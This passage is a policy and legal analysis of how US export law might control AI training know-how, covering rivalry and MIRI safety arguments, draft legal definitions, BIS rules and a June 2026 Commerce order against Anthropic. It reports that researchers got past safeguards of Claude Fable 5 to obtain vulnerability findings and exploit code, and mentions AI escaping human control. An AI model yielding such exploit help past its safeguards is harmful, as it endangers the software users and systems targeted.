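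Even if a lot of know-how is leaking, an export control may be the wrong remedy, because hackers would ignore a licensing requirement. Toner describes three losses of trade secrets in some detail, and none was a sale: the OpenAI intrusion, an engineer's theft of files from Google, and a breach at a supplier of training data. A licensing rule mainly affects people who share know-how openly and would obey the law, such as a company negotiating a partnership or an engineer considering a job abroad. Hawley has pointed to one alleged case of willing help: a former Facebook executive testified that the company secretly helped China develop advanced AI. Unless such cases are common, someone who accepts the rest of the argument should prefer Aschenbrenner's remedy to a licensing system.

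Either remedy would slow American research. Aschenbrenner answers that progress at 90 percent of full speed, kept secret, is better for the country than full-speed progress that rivals steal at once. His argument holds even if rivals steal much less than everything. At his rate, a 10 percent slowdown cuts the yearly gain from 3.2-fold to 2.8-fold. If half of the progress (measured in logarithms) stays secret today, security would have to raise that share to 56 percent for the American lead to grow as fast as before. The tradeoff is worse for a broad ban that drives away foreign researchers, whose contributions Toner calls enormous. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argue in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the Hawley bill could harm the American technical lead it is meant to protect.

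### The safety argument

MIRI's researchers worry about superintelligence no matter who builds it. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, so governments should prevent its creation for now. Governments can do this by limiting compute, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that officials can find and watch. But better methods reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so a fixed limit would permit stronger models every year, and dangerous training would eventually fit on computers that nobody monitors. MIRI's researchers conclude that governments must restrict the research as well.

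Many people reject the argument's first step because they do not expect AI to escape human control. Scher and colleagues answer that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that no other industry would accept such odds. But people who think the risk is high can still reject their conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and his company wants democracies to build the technology first. Anthropic and MIRI disagree about whether a careful developer with a lead could make superintelligence safe. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months would help, while MIRI expects the problem to take much longer to solve.

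The claim about falling compute needs is easier to check. On the draft's assumptions, 16 unmonitored H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes a banned training run impractical. If methods improve threefold a year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in eight months one year after the treaty begins, and in less than three months a year later. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as quickly, and Scher and colleagues already expect a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce. They fear that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

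That calculation uses Ho and colleagues' historical average. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain came from techniques that are worth more in larger runs. If future techniques follow that pattern, consumer computers would take longer to become dangerous than a steady threefold rate implies. Scher and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that averages hide sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress, and note that the next such invention might come with little warning. A new approach outside deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

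A limit on compute would also slow the research, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. But Barnett's figure is eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone own twice that many without monitoring. For MIRI, the finding that suggests Chinese laboratories could manage without American secrets is therefore also evidence that a limit on chips would leave much of the research unaffected. The limit would still hinder large-scale tests.

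Finally, the argument depends on the ban covering every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the plan to nuclear nonproliferation agreements. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea obtained nuclear weapons despite the main treaty. The draft is therefore stricter, on the premise that even one failure would be intolerable. Tracking researchers and concentrating chips could also serve an authoritarian government well. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider the present course worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people.

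### Whether governments can control ideas at all

Both arguments assume that a government can keep a technique from spreading. Nicholas Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). He thinks regulating algorithmic breakthroughs would probably not work for long and would be too burdensome. Officials would struggle to know which ideas to regulate, and researchers would have to register possible breakthroughs with the government, which could abuse that power. He points out that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, with little information about how it worked. Caputo would allow restrictions only in extremely narrow and dangerous areas. He suggests that intellectual property law might achieve some of the same goals, for example by letting governments buy out patents.

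Scher replies that DeepSeek was doing legal work that investors would fund, which would no longer be true under an outright ban. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut effort on it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also covers only human effort, and Scher expects AI systems, which are easy to copy and hard to detect, to do much of the research by the time a treaty takes effect. The reply does not support an export control alone, because Chinese laboratories would remain free to do the research themselves.

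Caputo's objection about time is a bigger problem for the safety argument. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) finds that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. A delay of a year or two might be enough for Aschenbrenner, who wants a lead of that length, but it would not be enough for MIRI, which is planning for decades.

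A government that went ahead would still have to choose what to restrict, because exporters need to know what is on the list. RAND's study of algorithmic insights describes how to protect an insight against a given attacker but deliberately does not cover which insights deserve protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on what developers should share or keep secret. They describe the choice between spreading and controlling broadly useful techniques as "highly contested" and add that the answer may change as new capabilities appear.

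### Where the two arguments lead to different rules

Suppose an American company discovers a technique that halves the compute needed for training. Both arguments imply that the technique should not go to an unmonitored laboratory in China, but they lead to different conclusions about most other uses.

| What the company wants to do | Rule implied by the rivalry argument | Rule implied by the safety argument |
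|---|---|---|
| Sell it to a Chinese developer | Forbid | Forbid |
| Sell it to a developer in an allied country | Allow, if the buyer can keep it secret | Forbid |
| License it to an American competitor | Allow, on the same condition | Forbid |
| Publish it | Forbid, since China could read it | Forbid |
| Use it in its own next frontier model | Allow | Forbid |

The Hawley bill fits the middle column, since its export ban names only China. MIRI thinks exempting allies and domestic rivals would defeat the purpose, because a model trained in London or San Francisco would be as dangerous as one trained in Beijing. Even a perfect export control would leave the inventor free to use the technique, which is what MIRI most wants to stop. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high if the US government races for AI dominance.

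Supporters of controls also disagree about secrecy. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, so they would have to find out what those methods are. The United States and China could each veto decisions by the body that keeps the approved list. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up the American lead and could expose sensitive information to other countries. They accept this in exchange for a halt, while Aschenbrenner wants to prevent it.

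## Writing a legal definition of the controlled know-how

A licensing rule for know-how needs a definition that an engineer or company lawyer can apply before a transfer. BIS could define controlled chips by their rated performance, which manufacturers already measure, but know-how has no such rating. A drafter can name particular techniques, set a minimum efficiency gain, cover everything the largest developers keep secret, or rely on the existing legal test of what a controlled item requires. Each option misses some valuable techniques or covers many harmless ones.

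### RAND's definition

A legal definition could start from RAND's definition of algorithmic insights as novel techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include both the idea and its practical implementation, and they sort insights into three categories. Training-time insights include model designs, training algorithms, discoveries about how performance scales, and data-cleaning methods. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run, usually at low cost. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better at answering. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits.

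A control on efficiency know-how would draw mostly on RAND's training-time category, but the categories overlap. RAND lists distillation and mixture-of-experts routing under inference, although both can also reduce training compute. A rule that used only the training-time category could leave both uncontrolled.

The exclusions have a similar gap. RAND leaves out raw datasets but includes methods of curating data, so a recipe for filtering web pages is an insight and the unfiltered pages are not. The filtered pages are harder to classify. A company could withhold its recipe but send a foreign partner the 10 trillion tokens that the recipe selected. The partner would get most of the recipe's benefit for its next model. It could also compare the selected pages with ordinary web pages and train a small program to imitate the recipe's choices.

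RAND wrote the definition for companies deciding what to protect, and assumed that each company would judge for itself which insights are sensitive. A company can settle a doubtful case by asking its chief scientist whether a technique is "novel" or improves anything "materially". If an export control used the same words, an exporter who misjudged them could be prosecuted, and the prosecutor would need a way to prove the exporter wrong.

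### Why valuable know-how is not easier to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list six properties of an insight, all of which are relevant to drafting a definition. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily the insight leaks, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an attacker wants it.

| Property | What it describes | Consequence for a legal definition |
|---|---|---|
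| Size and complexity | A few sentences, or tens of thousands of lines of code | A rule limited to files would miss the smallest techniques |
| Access | How many staff need the insight for their work | The rule has to bind engineers and IT staff as well as researchers |
| Medium and location | Code, documents, slides, weights or memory | One technique can be "software" in one form and "technology" in another |
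| Observability | Whether outsiders can infer it from the product | Officials can safely name a visible technique, but rivals already know of it |
| Transferability | Whether it works on other models, hardware and tasks | A widely useful technique is hard to tie to one controlled item |
| Shelf life | How long before others find it or something better replaces it | A list entry may outlast the secret |

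RAND finds no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. This is because an insight is valuable if it improves many models for a long time, but easy to defend if it is bulky and few people need it. The transformer's attention mechanism improved almost every kind of model but can be explained in a short conversation. A custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code but be of little use on anyone else's hardware. A valuable insight can even be harder to protect, because a company that wants its full benefit has to tell more of its staff about it.

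A legal definition therefore can't use size as a measure of importance. A rule that covered only large technical packages would be easier to enforce, but it would exempt an idea like attention. RAND avoids the problem by setting security levels for a whole organisation instead of matching safeguards to types of insight. A control list can't do this because it has to describe what it controls.

### The 2025 control on model weights

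The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried something similar once, for model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published on January 15, 2025, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS placed the entry among its technology controls and described the weights directly, by the computation used to train them. A future entry for know-how could also describe the know-how directly, without any need to show a link to a listed chip.

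Developers could apply the threshold because they already plan their training runs as a fixed number of operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, put the threshold at roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models of the time.

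BIS then narrowed the entry with exemptions. It did not control weights that a developer had published. A closed model built on a published one was also exempt if the extra training stayed within a limit, which the preamble to the rule set at 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Perkins Coie gives the fixed figure as 2.5 × 10²⁵. BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open-weight model, reasoning that no one would have a motive to steal them. A company could classify its own model using official guidance or ask BIS to do it.

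That last exemption is clever because the control recedes as open models improve, without BIS having to rewrite the rule. But BIS expressed it in operations, and a count of operations can mislead when some companies have more efficient training methods than others. Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with public methods. A company with secret methods that are three times as efficient trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which gives it twice the open model's effective compute. This better model would be exempt if the threshold is the number of operations needed to match the open model with public methods (3 × 10²⁶), but it would need a licence if the threshold is the number needed with the company's own methods (10²⁶). In explaining the exemption, BIS did not specify whose methods count.

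The preamble does discuss algorithms, mainly as a reason for concentrating on weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that model designs and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse-engineer than new weights are to train, and that a hostile country that obtained them would still need either the weights or thousands of advanced chips. To explain why open models lagged behind closed ones, BIS also cited "proprietary algorithmic advances" that gave closed models more capability from the same computing resources. These advances are efficiency know-how, but none of the measures listed in the preamble requires a licence for them. BIS's argument for concentrating on weights holds for a country with few chips but is much weaker for one that already has thousands.

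The definition has no enforcement record. On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the department acknowledged to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO later decided that the instruction not to enforce was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law firm Pillsbury reports. In mid-2026, BIS had still not formally rescinded the framework, according to a review by another firm, Miller & Chevalier. It did so in its remote-access rule, which WilmerHale dates to November 15, 2026. That rule also removed a provision extending 4E091 to weights trained abroad on US-controlled hardware,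 according to Holland & Knight.

### A list of named techniques

A list of techniques is the easiest definition for exporters to follow, because they only have to compare what they plan to send with the list. BIS would have the harder job of finding out which secret techniques exist, deciding which ones matter and describing them precisely. It would have to get most of this information from the companies that own the secrets.

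A precise description could also reveal the secret, because the control list is public. A competent engineer could learn what to try next from an entry for "optimisers that re-estimate curvature on every tenth batch of data" (an invented example). A vaguer entry such as "advanced optimisers" would reveal nothing, but it would cover many ordinary methods. BIS could instead send the owner a private letter requiring a licence for the technique. This would keep the secret but would not bind another company that discovered the same technique.

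Officials could safely name techniques that outsiders have already noticed. RAND's example of an easily observed insight is the concept of reasoning models, which anyone could infer from using one. But once outsiders have noticed a technique, rivals have the idea and lack only the details, which a short entry leaves out.

A list would also go out of date quickly. RAND notes that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay uniquely valuable for years. BIS took 18 months to remove 4E091 after announcing that it would, though politics probably explains some of that delay. If updates to the list took that long, many entries would describe techniques that had become common knowledge, and the newest secrets would be missing.

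Control lists suit systems with a particular use better than general training methods. SIPRI's analysis suggests adding entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition systems, with technical parameters to simplify classification. Unlike a facial recognition system, a better way to train any model has no specific function for an official to specify.

### A minimum gain over public methods

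A drafter could instead control any unpublished technique whose compute-equivalent gain over the best public method exceeds some figure, say 1.5. This is the most direct way to target efficiency, and the rule wouldn't have to describe the technique. Like the open-weight exemption in 4E091, it would adjust automatically, since a technique would no longer be controlled once someone published another that was as good.

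The exporter would have to measure the gain against a reference method, which BIS would have to publish and keep up to date. BIS would also have to specify the training data, the measure of performance and how carefully the settings of each method must be tuned. It would have to set the amount of compute for the comparison too, because many techniques produce bigger gains in larger runs.

Suppose a technique is worth a factor of 1.2 in a run of 10²¹ operations and a factor of 2 in a run of 10²⁵, and that the gain grows steadily on a logarithmic scale in between. With C for the compute of the plain version, the gain is

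f(C) = 1.2 × (C / 10²¹)^0.0555

Between the two known points, the gain rises from 1.2 to 2 while compute rises by a factor of 10⁴, so the exponent is log₁₀(2/1.2)/4 ≈ 0.0555. The gain reaches the legal limit of 1.5 at about 5.6 × 10²² operations. An exporter who correctly measures the gain below that point will find that the technique needs no licence, even though an equally correct test above it would show that it does.

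Testing at the larger scale takes far more computation. The plain version takes 10²⁵ operations and the improved version takes half as many, so the comparison takes 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes for Nvidia's H100 chips, 1,000 of them would need almost six months to run it. The comparison at 10²¹ operations takes about three weeks on a single chip. Few companies would run the large test just to learn whether they could share an improvement.

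They could run small tests and extrapolate. At 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, the formula gives gains of 1.06, 1.20 and 1.36, and extending a line through those points gives the correct answer of 2 at 10²⁵. But if the lowest measurement is 5 percent too high and the highest is 5 percent too low, a line through those two gives 1.6. With the errors reversed, it gives 2.4. Errors of that size could therefore change whether the estimated gain exceeds a limit of 2, but not whether it exceeds a limit of 1.5. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues over a thousandfold increase in compute, which an exporter could dispute in good faith.

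Other techniques help less as training runs get larger. If a filtering recipe improves efficiency by a factor of 2 in small runs and 1.2 in large ones, it would be controlled if tested at small scale but not if tested at frontier scale. BIS could choose a test scale that matches the compute of the rivals it worries about, but it would need a good estimate of how much they have.

A company could also divide its know-how into pieces that each fall below the limit. Eight techniques that each improve training efficiency by a factor of 1.1 would together improve it by a factor of 2.1 if their gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues found that they often don't. The rule would therefore have to specify whether the exporter tests each technique or the whole package, since either test could give the higher figure.

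### All unpublished methods of large developers

Another draft would define the controlled know-how by who owns it, not by technique. Any developer that had trained a model with more than a given number of operations would need a licence to transfer any of its unpublished training methods. The developer would count its operations, as 4E091 required, and nobody would have to measure what a technique is worth. This is the easiest of the four drafts to apply day to day, because an engineer at a covered company would need to know only whether a method was public.

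However, this definition would be very broad. A large developer's unpublished methods include important secrets, but also the settings of abandoned experiments, workarounds for faulty chips and advice to customers on adapting a model. A technique that saves 1 percent would need the same licence as one that saves two-thirds. BIS would receive either many applications about trivial matters or, more likely, very few applications because many developers would quietly fail to comply.

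"Unpublished" is also hard to define for methods. For models, 4E091 could specify how much extra training turned a published model into a new one, because the change can be measured in operations. Nobody has a similar unit for methods. If a company alters one line of a published optimiser, that line may be worthless or may be the whole secret. RAND's definition has the same difficulty, because it counts public knowledge in a proprietary implementation as an insight, and that describes almost everything a company runs.

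The draft would miss know-how from smaller organisations. Barnett's study of two open-weight models suggests that many useful discoveries take only a few chips. A university group or a start-up that made such a discovery and kept it secret could sell it without a licence. An efficient developer might also escape. A company whose methods were three times as efficient could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using about 7 × 10²⁵, and remain below a threshold of 10²⁶. BIS could lower the threshold, but that would bring in more companies with few secrets worth controlling.

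### Know-how "required" for a controlled item

The remaining draft would add no new concept to export law. It would rely on two tests in the Wassenaar standards, which SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann applied to AI. The first is that information must be "required" for a listed item's controlled characteristics. The second applies to software that the list does not describe by its own technical parameters. Such software counts if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item, for example because it enables a specific function of that item. Some countries interpret this second test more strictly than others.

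Brockmann suggests looking for evidence of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms show hardly any, so they would mostly fail the "required" test. Training data shows more purpose as people select, structure and label it for a particular task. Arms makers often prepare or commission their own data, which makes the link to a weapon easier to establish. This approach works for a targeting system, but the developer of a general-purpose language model wants it to be good at everything, so there is little evidence to connect any one method with a controlled use.

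A drafter would also have to choose the controlled item. If it is an advanced chip, the relevant characteristics are those in entry 3A090, chiefly the chip's total processing performance. A better optimiser does not raise that figure. Information on designing or manufacturing the chip would meet the test, but it is not training know-how.

The other choice is to revive the control on models and attach know-how to that. With a threshold like the one in 4E091, the controlled characteristic would be 10²⁶ operations of training. Methods for coordinating tens of thousands of chips in one run might then be "required", since they help a developer reach the threshold. But a technique that halves the computation helps the developer stay below it, so a literal reading of "required" would exclude the know-how the control was meant to cover. A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem, but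 it would still be hard to call any one technique "required", because the developer could usually reach the same capability with more chips or a different method.

BIS or its counterparts abroad could publish guidance on how they interpret the two tests, which Brockmann recommends in any case. Guidance could make the tests more predictable, but it could hardly extend them to every useful training method without also covering ordinary commercial software. Brockmann warns that controlling all transfers of widely applicable data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

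### Five cases under the four drafts

The drafts differ most clearly when applied to particular know-how. Suppose a large American developer has five unpublished things: a new optimiser, a rule for choosing a large model's settings from tests on small ones, a recipe for filtering training data, a low-level program that makes a particular AI chip perform a training step faster, and the knowledge that a promising approach does not work.

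| Know-how | Named list | Minimum gain | Large developers' methods | "Required" or "specially designed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Covered once officials name it | Covered if the gain is large enough at the test scale | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Rule for settings | Covered once officials name it | Depends on how well the comparison model is tuned | Covered | Probably not covered |
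| Filtering recipe | Covered once officials name it | Depends on the test scale and the raw data | Covered | Not covered unless it serves a listed use |
| Low-level chip program | Covered once officials name it | Missed if the test counts operations | Covered if "methods" includes code | Possibly covered, as software |
| Failed approach | Hard to name without disclosing it | Missed | Covered only if "methods" includes results | Not covered |

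The rule for settings shows a weakness in measuring gains on a single training run. Suppose a developer without the rule finds good settings by making five trial runs, each a tenth the size of the final one. These trials add half the computation of the final run. A developer with the rule can skip them and save a third of the total. But if the exporter compares two well-tuned final runs, they perform equally well and the measured gain is 1, meaning no improvement. If the comparison run is badly tuned, the measured gain might be 1.5 or more. An exporter who wants to avoid a licence therefore has a reason to tune the comparison model carefully.

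A test based on operations misses the chip program for a different reason. If the program lets each chip do 1.5 times as much useful work per hour, it is equivalent to having 50% more chips, but the number of operations needed to train the model stays the same. A test based on chip-hours would capture the gain, but it would have to specify the chip, since a program written for Nvidia hardware may be useless on Huawei's.

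The program's dependence on one chip also makes it the best candidate under the "specially designed" test, provided that the entry covers software for using the chip as well as software for designing or making it. The optimiser has no such link because it would run on almost any hardware. The existing legal tests therefore make it easiest to control the least transferable know-how, although RAND regards highly transferable insights as the greater proliferation risk.

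The failed approach is the smallest of the five and perhaps the hardest to define. Suppose a laboratory has 20 promising ideas, a convincing test of each takes 10²³ operations, and two of them work. A rival that learns which 18 to skip saves 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about what 29 H100s could do in two years under the draft treaty's assumptions. An engineer could reveal one of the failures just by showing no interest when somebody mentions it. RAND's definition doesn't settle whether failed approaches are covered. A failed technique improves nothing, but RAND also wants to include all know-how that could meaningfully speed up someone else's progress, and a list of dead ends would do that.

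Only the large-developer draft can cover all five cases, and only if its wording includes code and experimental results. A drafter who found it too broad could borrow the structure of 4E091 by controlling everything a large developer keeps secret and then exempting any method that is no better than a published one. The company would have to compare methods only when it wanted the exemption, so most of the testing would be unnecessary. BIS would still have to choose the scale of the test, and a negative result would have no published method to compare with.

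## How United States export law could reach sales, licences and hiring

A definition of efficiency know-how has no legal force until officials attach a licence requirement to it. US law gives the Commerce Department several ways to do that, from a public entry on the control list to a private letter that binds one company on the day it arrives. The quicker ways involve less outside review. In June 2026 the department applied the quickest one to two AI models, and that episode is the best available guide to how a sudden control on training methods might work.

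### From a published list to a private letter

A new entry on the Commerce Control List is the most public route, because BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules. The rule can take effect before anyone comments on it, because ECRA exempts BIS from the consultation procedure that binds most federal agencies. For example, BIS released its rule on remote access to chips in mid-November 2026 and put it into force on November 19, but is taking comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

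Drafting a rule takes much longer. The Commerce Department had promised that rule since May 2025, and National Law Review reports that a draft went to the White House's regulatory reviewers in February 2026 and the administration withdrew it in March. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, finds that the United States has been slow to list AI at all, and thinks agencies have held back because many controls on AI software would not work. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), says BIS could publish a control on AI models in a holding category, 0Y521, once it knows which technical parameters concern it. BIS could presumably put a training technique there too.

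Under section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, the President must run a regular review with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread. They must also let the public comment. Officials would struggle to judge how far other countries had developed a secret training technique, because they would need to know what Chinese laboratories had already discovered.

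Once the agencies have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, unless one of the statute's exceptions applies. The State Department must propose the same control to the international regimes that coordinate export control lists. If a regime has not adopted it after three years, the responsible US agency can decide whether to keep the control without the regime.

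Section 4817 also allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export requires a licence, which the Commerce Department can do in a day. But these controls apply to technology that the agencies have already identified. On a plain reading, then, the Department can use them while it finishes a rule, but not in place of the review that identifies the technology.

End-use and end-user rules also cover unlisted items, and applying them requires no new control-list entry or review of the technique. BIS can extend them by adding recipients to its Entity List, a published blacklist. For know-how, this may be the most convenient of the existing routes, because officials would only have to name the laboratories that should not receive the secret, without describing it or measuring its value. They have been reluctant to name anyone lately. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that BIS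 had added no entity since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

BIS can act faster still by sending an is-informed letter, in which it tells one company that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once. In April 2025 Nvidia received such a letter about sales of its H20 chip to China and took a $5.5 billion charge. National Law Review notes that the only public record was Nvidia's securities filing, and that the government published nothing when it reversed its position in July. The letters often precede public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that BIS can issue the letters without the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review licence applications.

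The government can also restrict what Americans do for foreigners, even when no controlled item or information is transferred. Under ECRA this power covers help with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and with foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS has used it since October 2022 to require licences for Americans who support advanced chip manufacturing in China. An American would need a licence to tune training runs for a Chinese intelligence agency, even if all the advice came from textbooks, but this power would not cover the same advice given to a company that makes a shopping assistant.

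The ENFORCE Act, a House bill of May 2024, would have narrowed that gap by letting the Commerce Department require licences for Americans' activities relating to certain AI systems and to emerging technologies identified under section 4817. The AI systems covered were those that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. The emerging technologies category mattered more for know-how. If the agencies had identified a family of training methods, an American consultant in Shanghai could have needed a licence to work on them, and prosecutors would not have had to show which secret the consultant disclosed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

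### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was for general customers, while Mythos has fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

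The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration code.

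At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

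One of the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on was the interim-control power in section 4817. Kessler later said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the statute. The Commerce Department could answer that officials flagged AI as an emerging technology years ago, though flagging a whole field is much less specific than identifying two models. Within a week, four House members from both parties asked whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

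The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave BIS some factual basis for concern. But the firm knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians.

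Both grounds also assume that using a model counts as an export. A customer who types a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, adds that in 2016 BIS distinguished "potential access" to technology from its release, because potential access reveals nothing. The Commerce Department might reply that a rival can distil the model from enough of its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also, with difficulty, recover source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat showing someone a compiled program as a deemed export.

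One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It argued, among other things, that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic sanctions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay treats the export regulations as having no such exemption. However, section 4817 bars the Commerce Department from using its emerging-technology power on anything the sanctions exemption protects, so the exemption also limits one of the letter's two grounds.

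No court needed to rule quickly, because the government withdrew the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations. The letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it kept the licence requirement for Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day, though Mythos stayed restricted to approved organisations. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), the company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future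 releases and report malicious activity.

The episode lasted 18 days, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register. When asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal".

### How the same powers would apply to know-how

The June letters covered two named models and access to them, but imposed no requirement on the methods Anthropic had used to train them. A letter about those methods would avoid the weakest step in the department's argument, because a researcher who explains a data-filtering recipe to a foreign colleague is sharing the technology itself. BIS has treated that as a release for decades.

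The section 4817 ground would also carry over, since the statute covers technology and a training recipe is more clearly technology than a chatbot is. The missing interagency review would be just as much of a problem. The military-intelligence ground would be weaker, because a model that finds software flaws is obviously useful to a spy agency, while a more efficient optimiser is only one of many things that would help the agency train a better model.

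The biggest difference is how a company could comply. Anthropic could switch off a model within hours because the model ran on computers under its control, but a company can't erase a training recipe that 200 engineers remember. A company that received such a letter could lock its code and documents, but it would then have to keep its foreign researchers out of meetings about work that some of them had invented. Rozenshtein similarly argues that barring foreign staff from model weights might remove the people needed to fix the problem. The June 26 exemption offers a solution, since BIS could exempt a company's existing staff from the requirement while still controlling transfers to outsiders. BIS would probably have to include that exemption in the first letter.

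A letter binds only its recipient, so BIS would also have to find out which other laboratories had discovered the same technique and write to each of them.

### From selling chips to renting them out

The November 2026 rule moves BIS's controls from goods towards services. It requires a licence for chips bound for a foreign data centre once that centre supplies Chinese and other covered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over all the chips involved. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this threshold at 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of its newer B300s.

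The controlled item is still a chip, but the reason for the control is what the data centre does for its customers. If a data centre in Malaysia begins renting chips it already has to a Chinese developer and passes the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already provide "significant" computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that the licence would exempt them from.

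BIS also claims that part of this was already law under a 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads those words to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS has advised companies that broke the rule on this reading to report themselves.

Lawyers doubt that ECRA allows all of it. BIS reversed its own earlier advice on rented computing power, and it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to this kind of remote use. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Because BIS lobbied for this power, it is in a poor position to argue that it already had it. It can still argue that it is only controlling exported chips and what their owners do with them, as end-use rules have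 always done. That argument seems fairly strong for a new shipment and weaker for a machine that has been running in Johor for two years.

Know-how would be harder to control this way, because a service based on a secret method may involve no foreign hardware. Suppose an American company trains a model for a Chinese client in its own data centre in Virginia, using an efficient method that it never discloses, and sends the client the finished weights. The client gets most of the benefit of the method for that model. No know-how has left the company, the control list no longer has an entry for the weights, and the November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. To stop the deal, the government would need a rule that covers the service.

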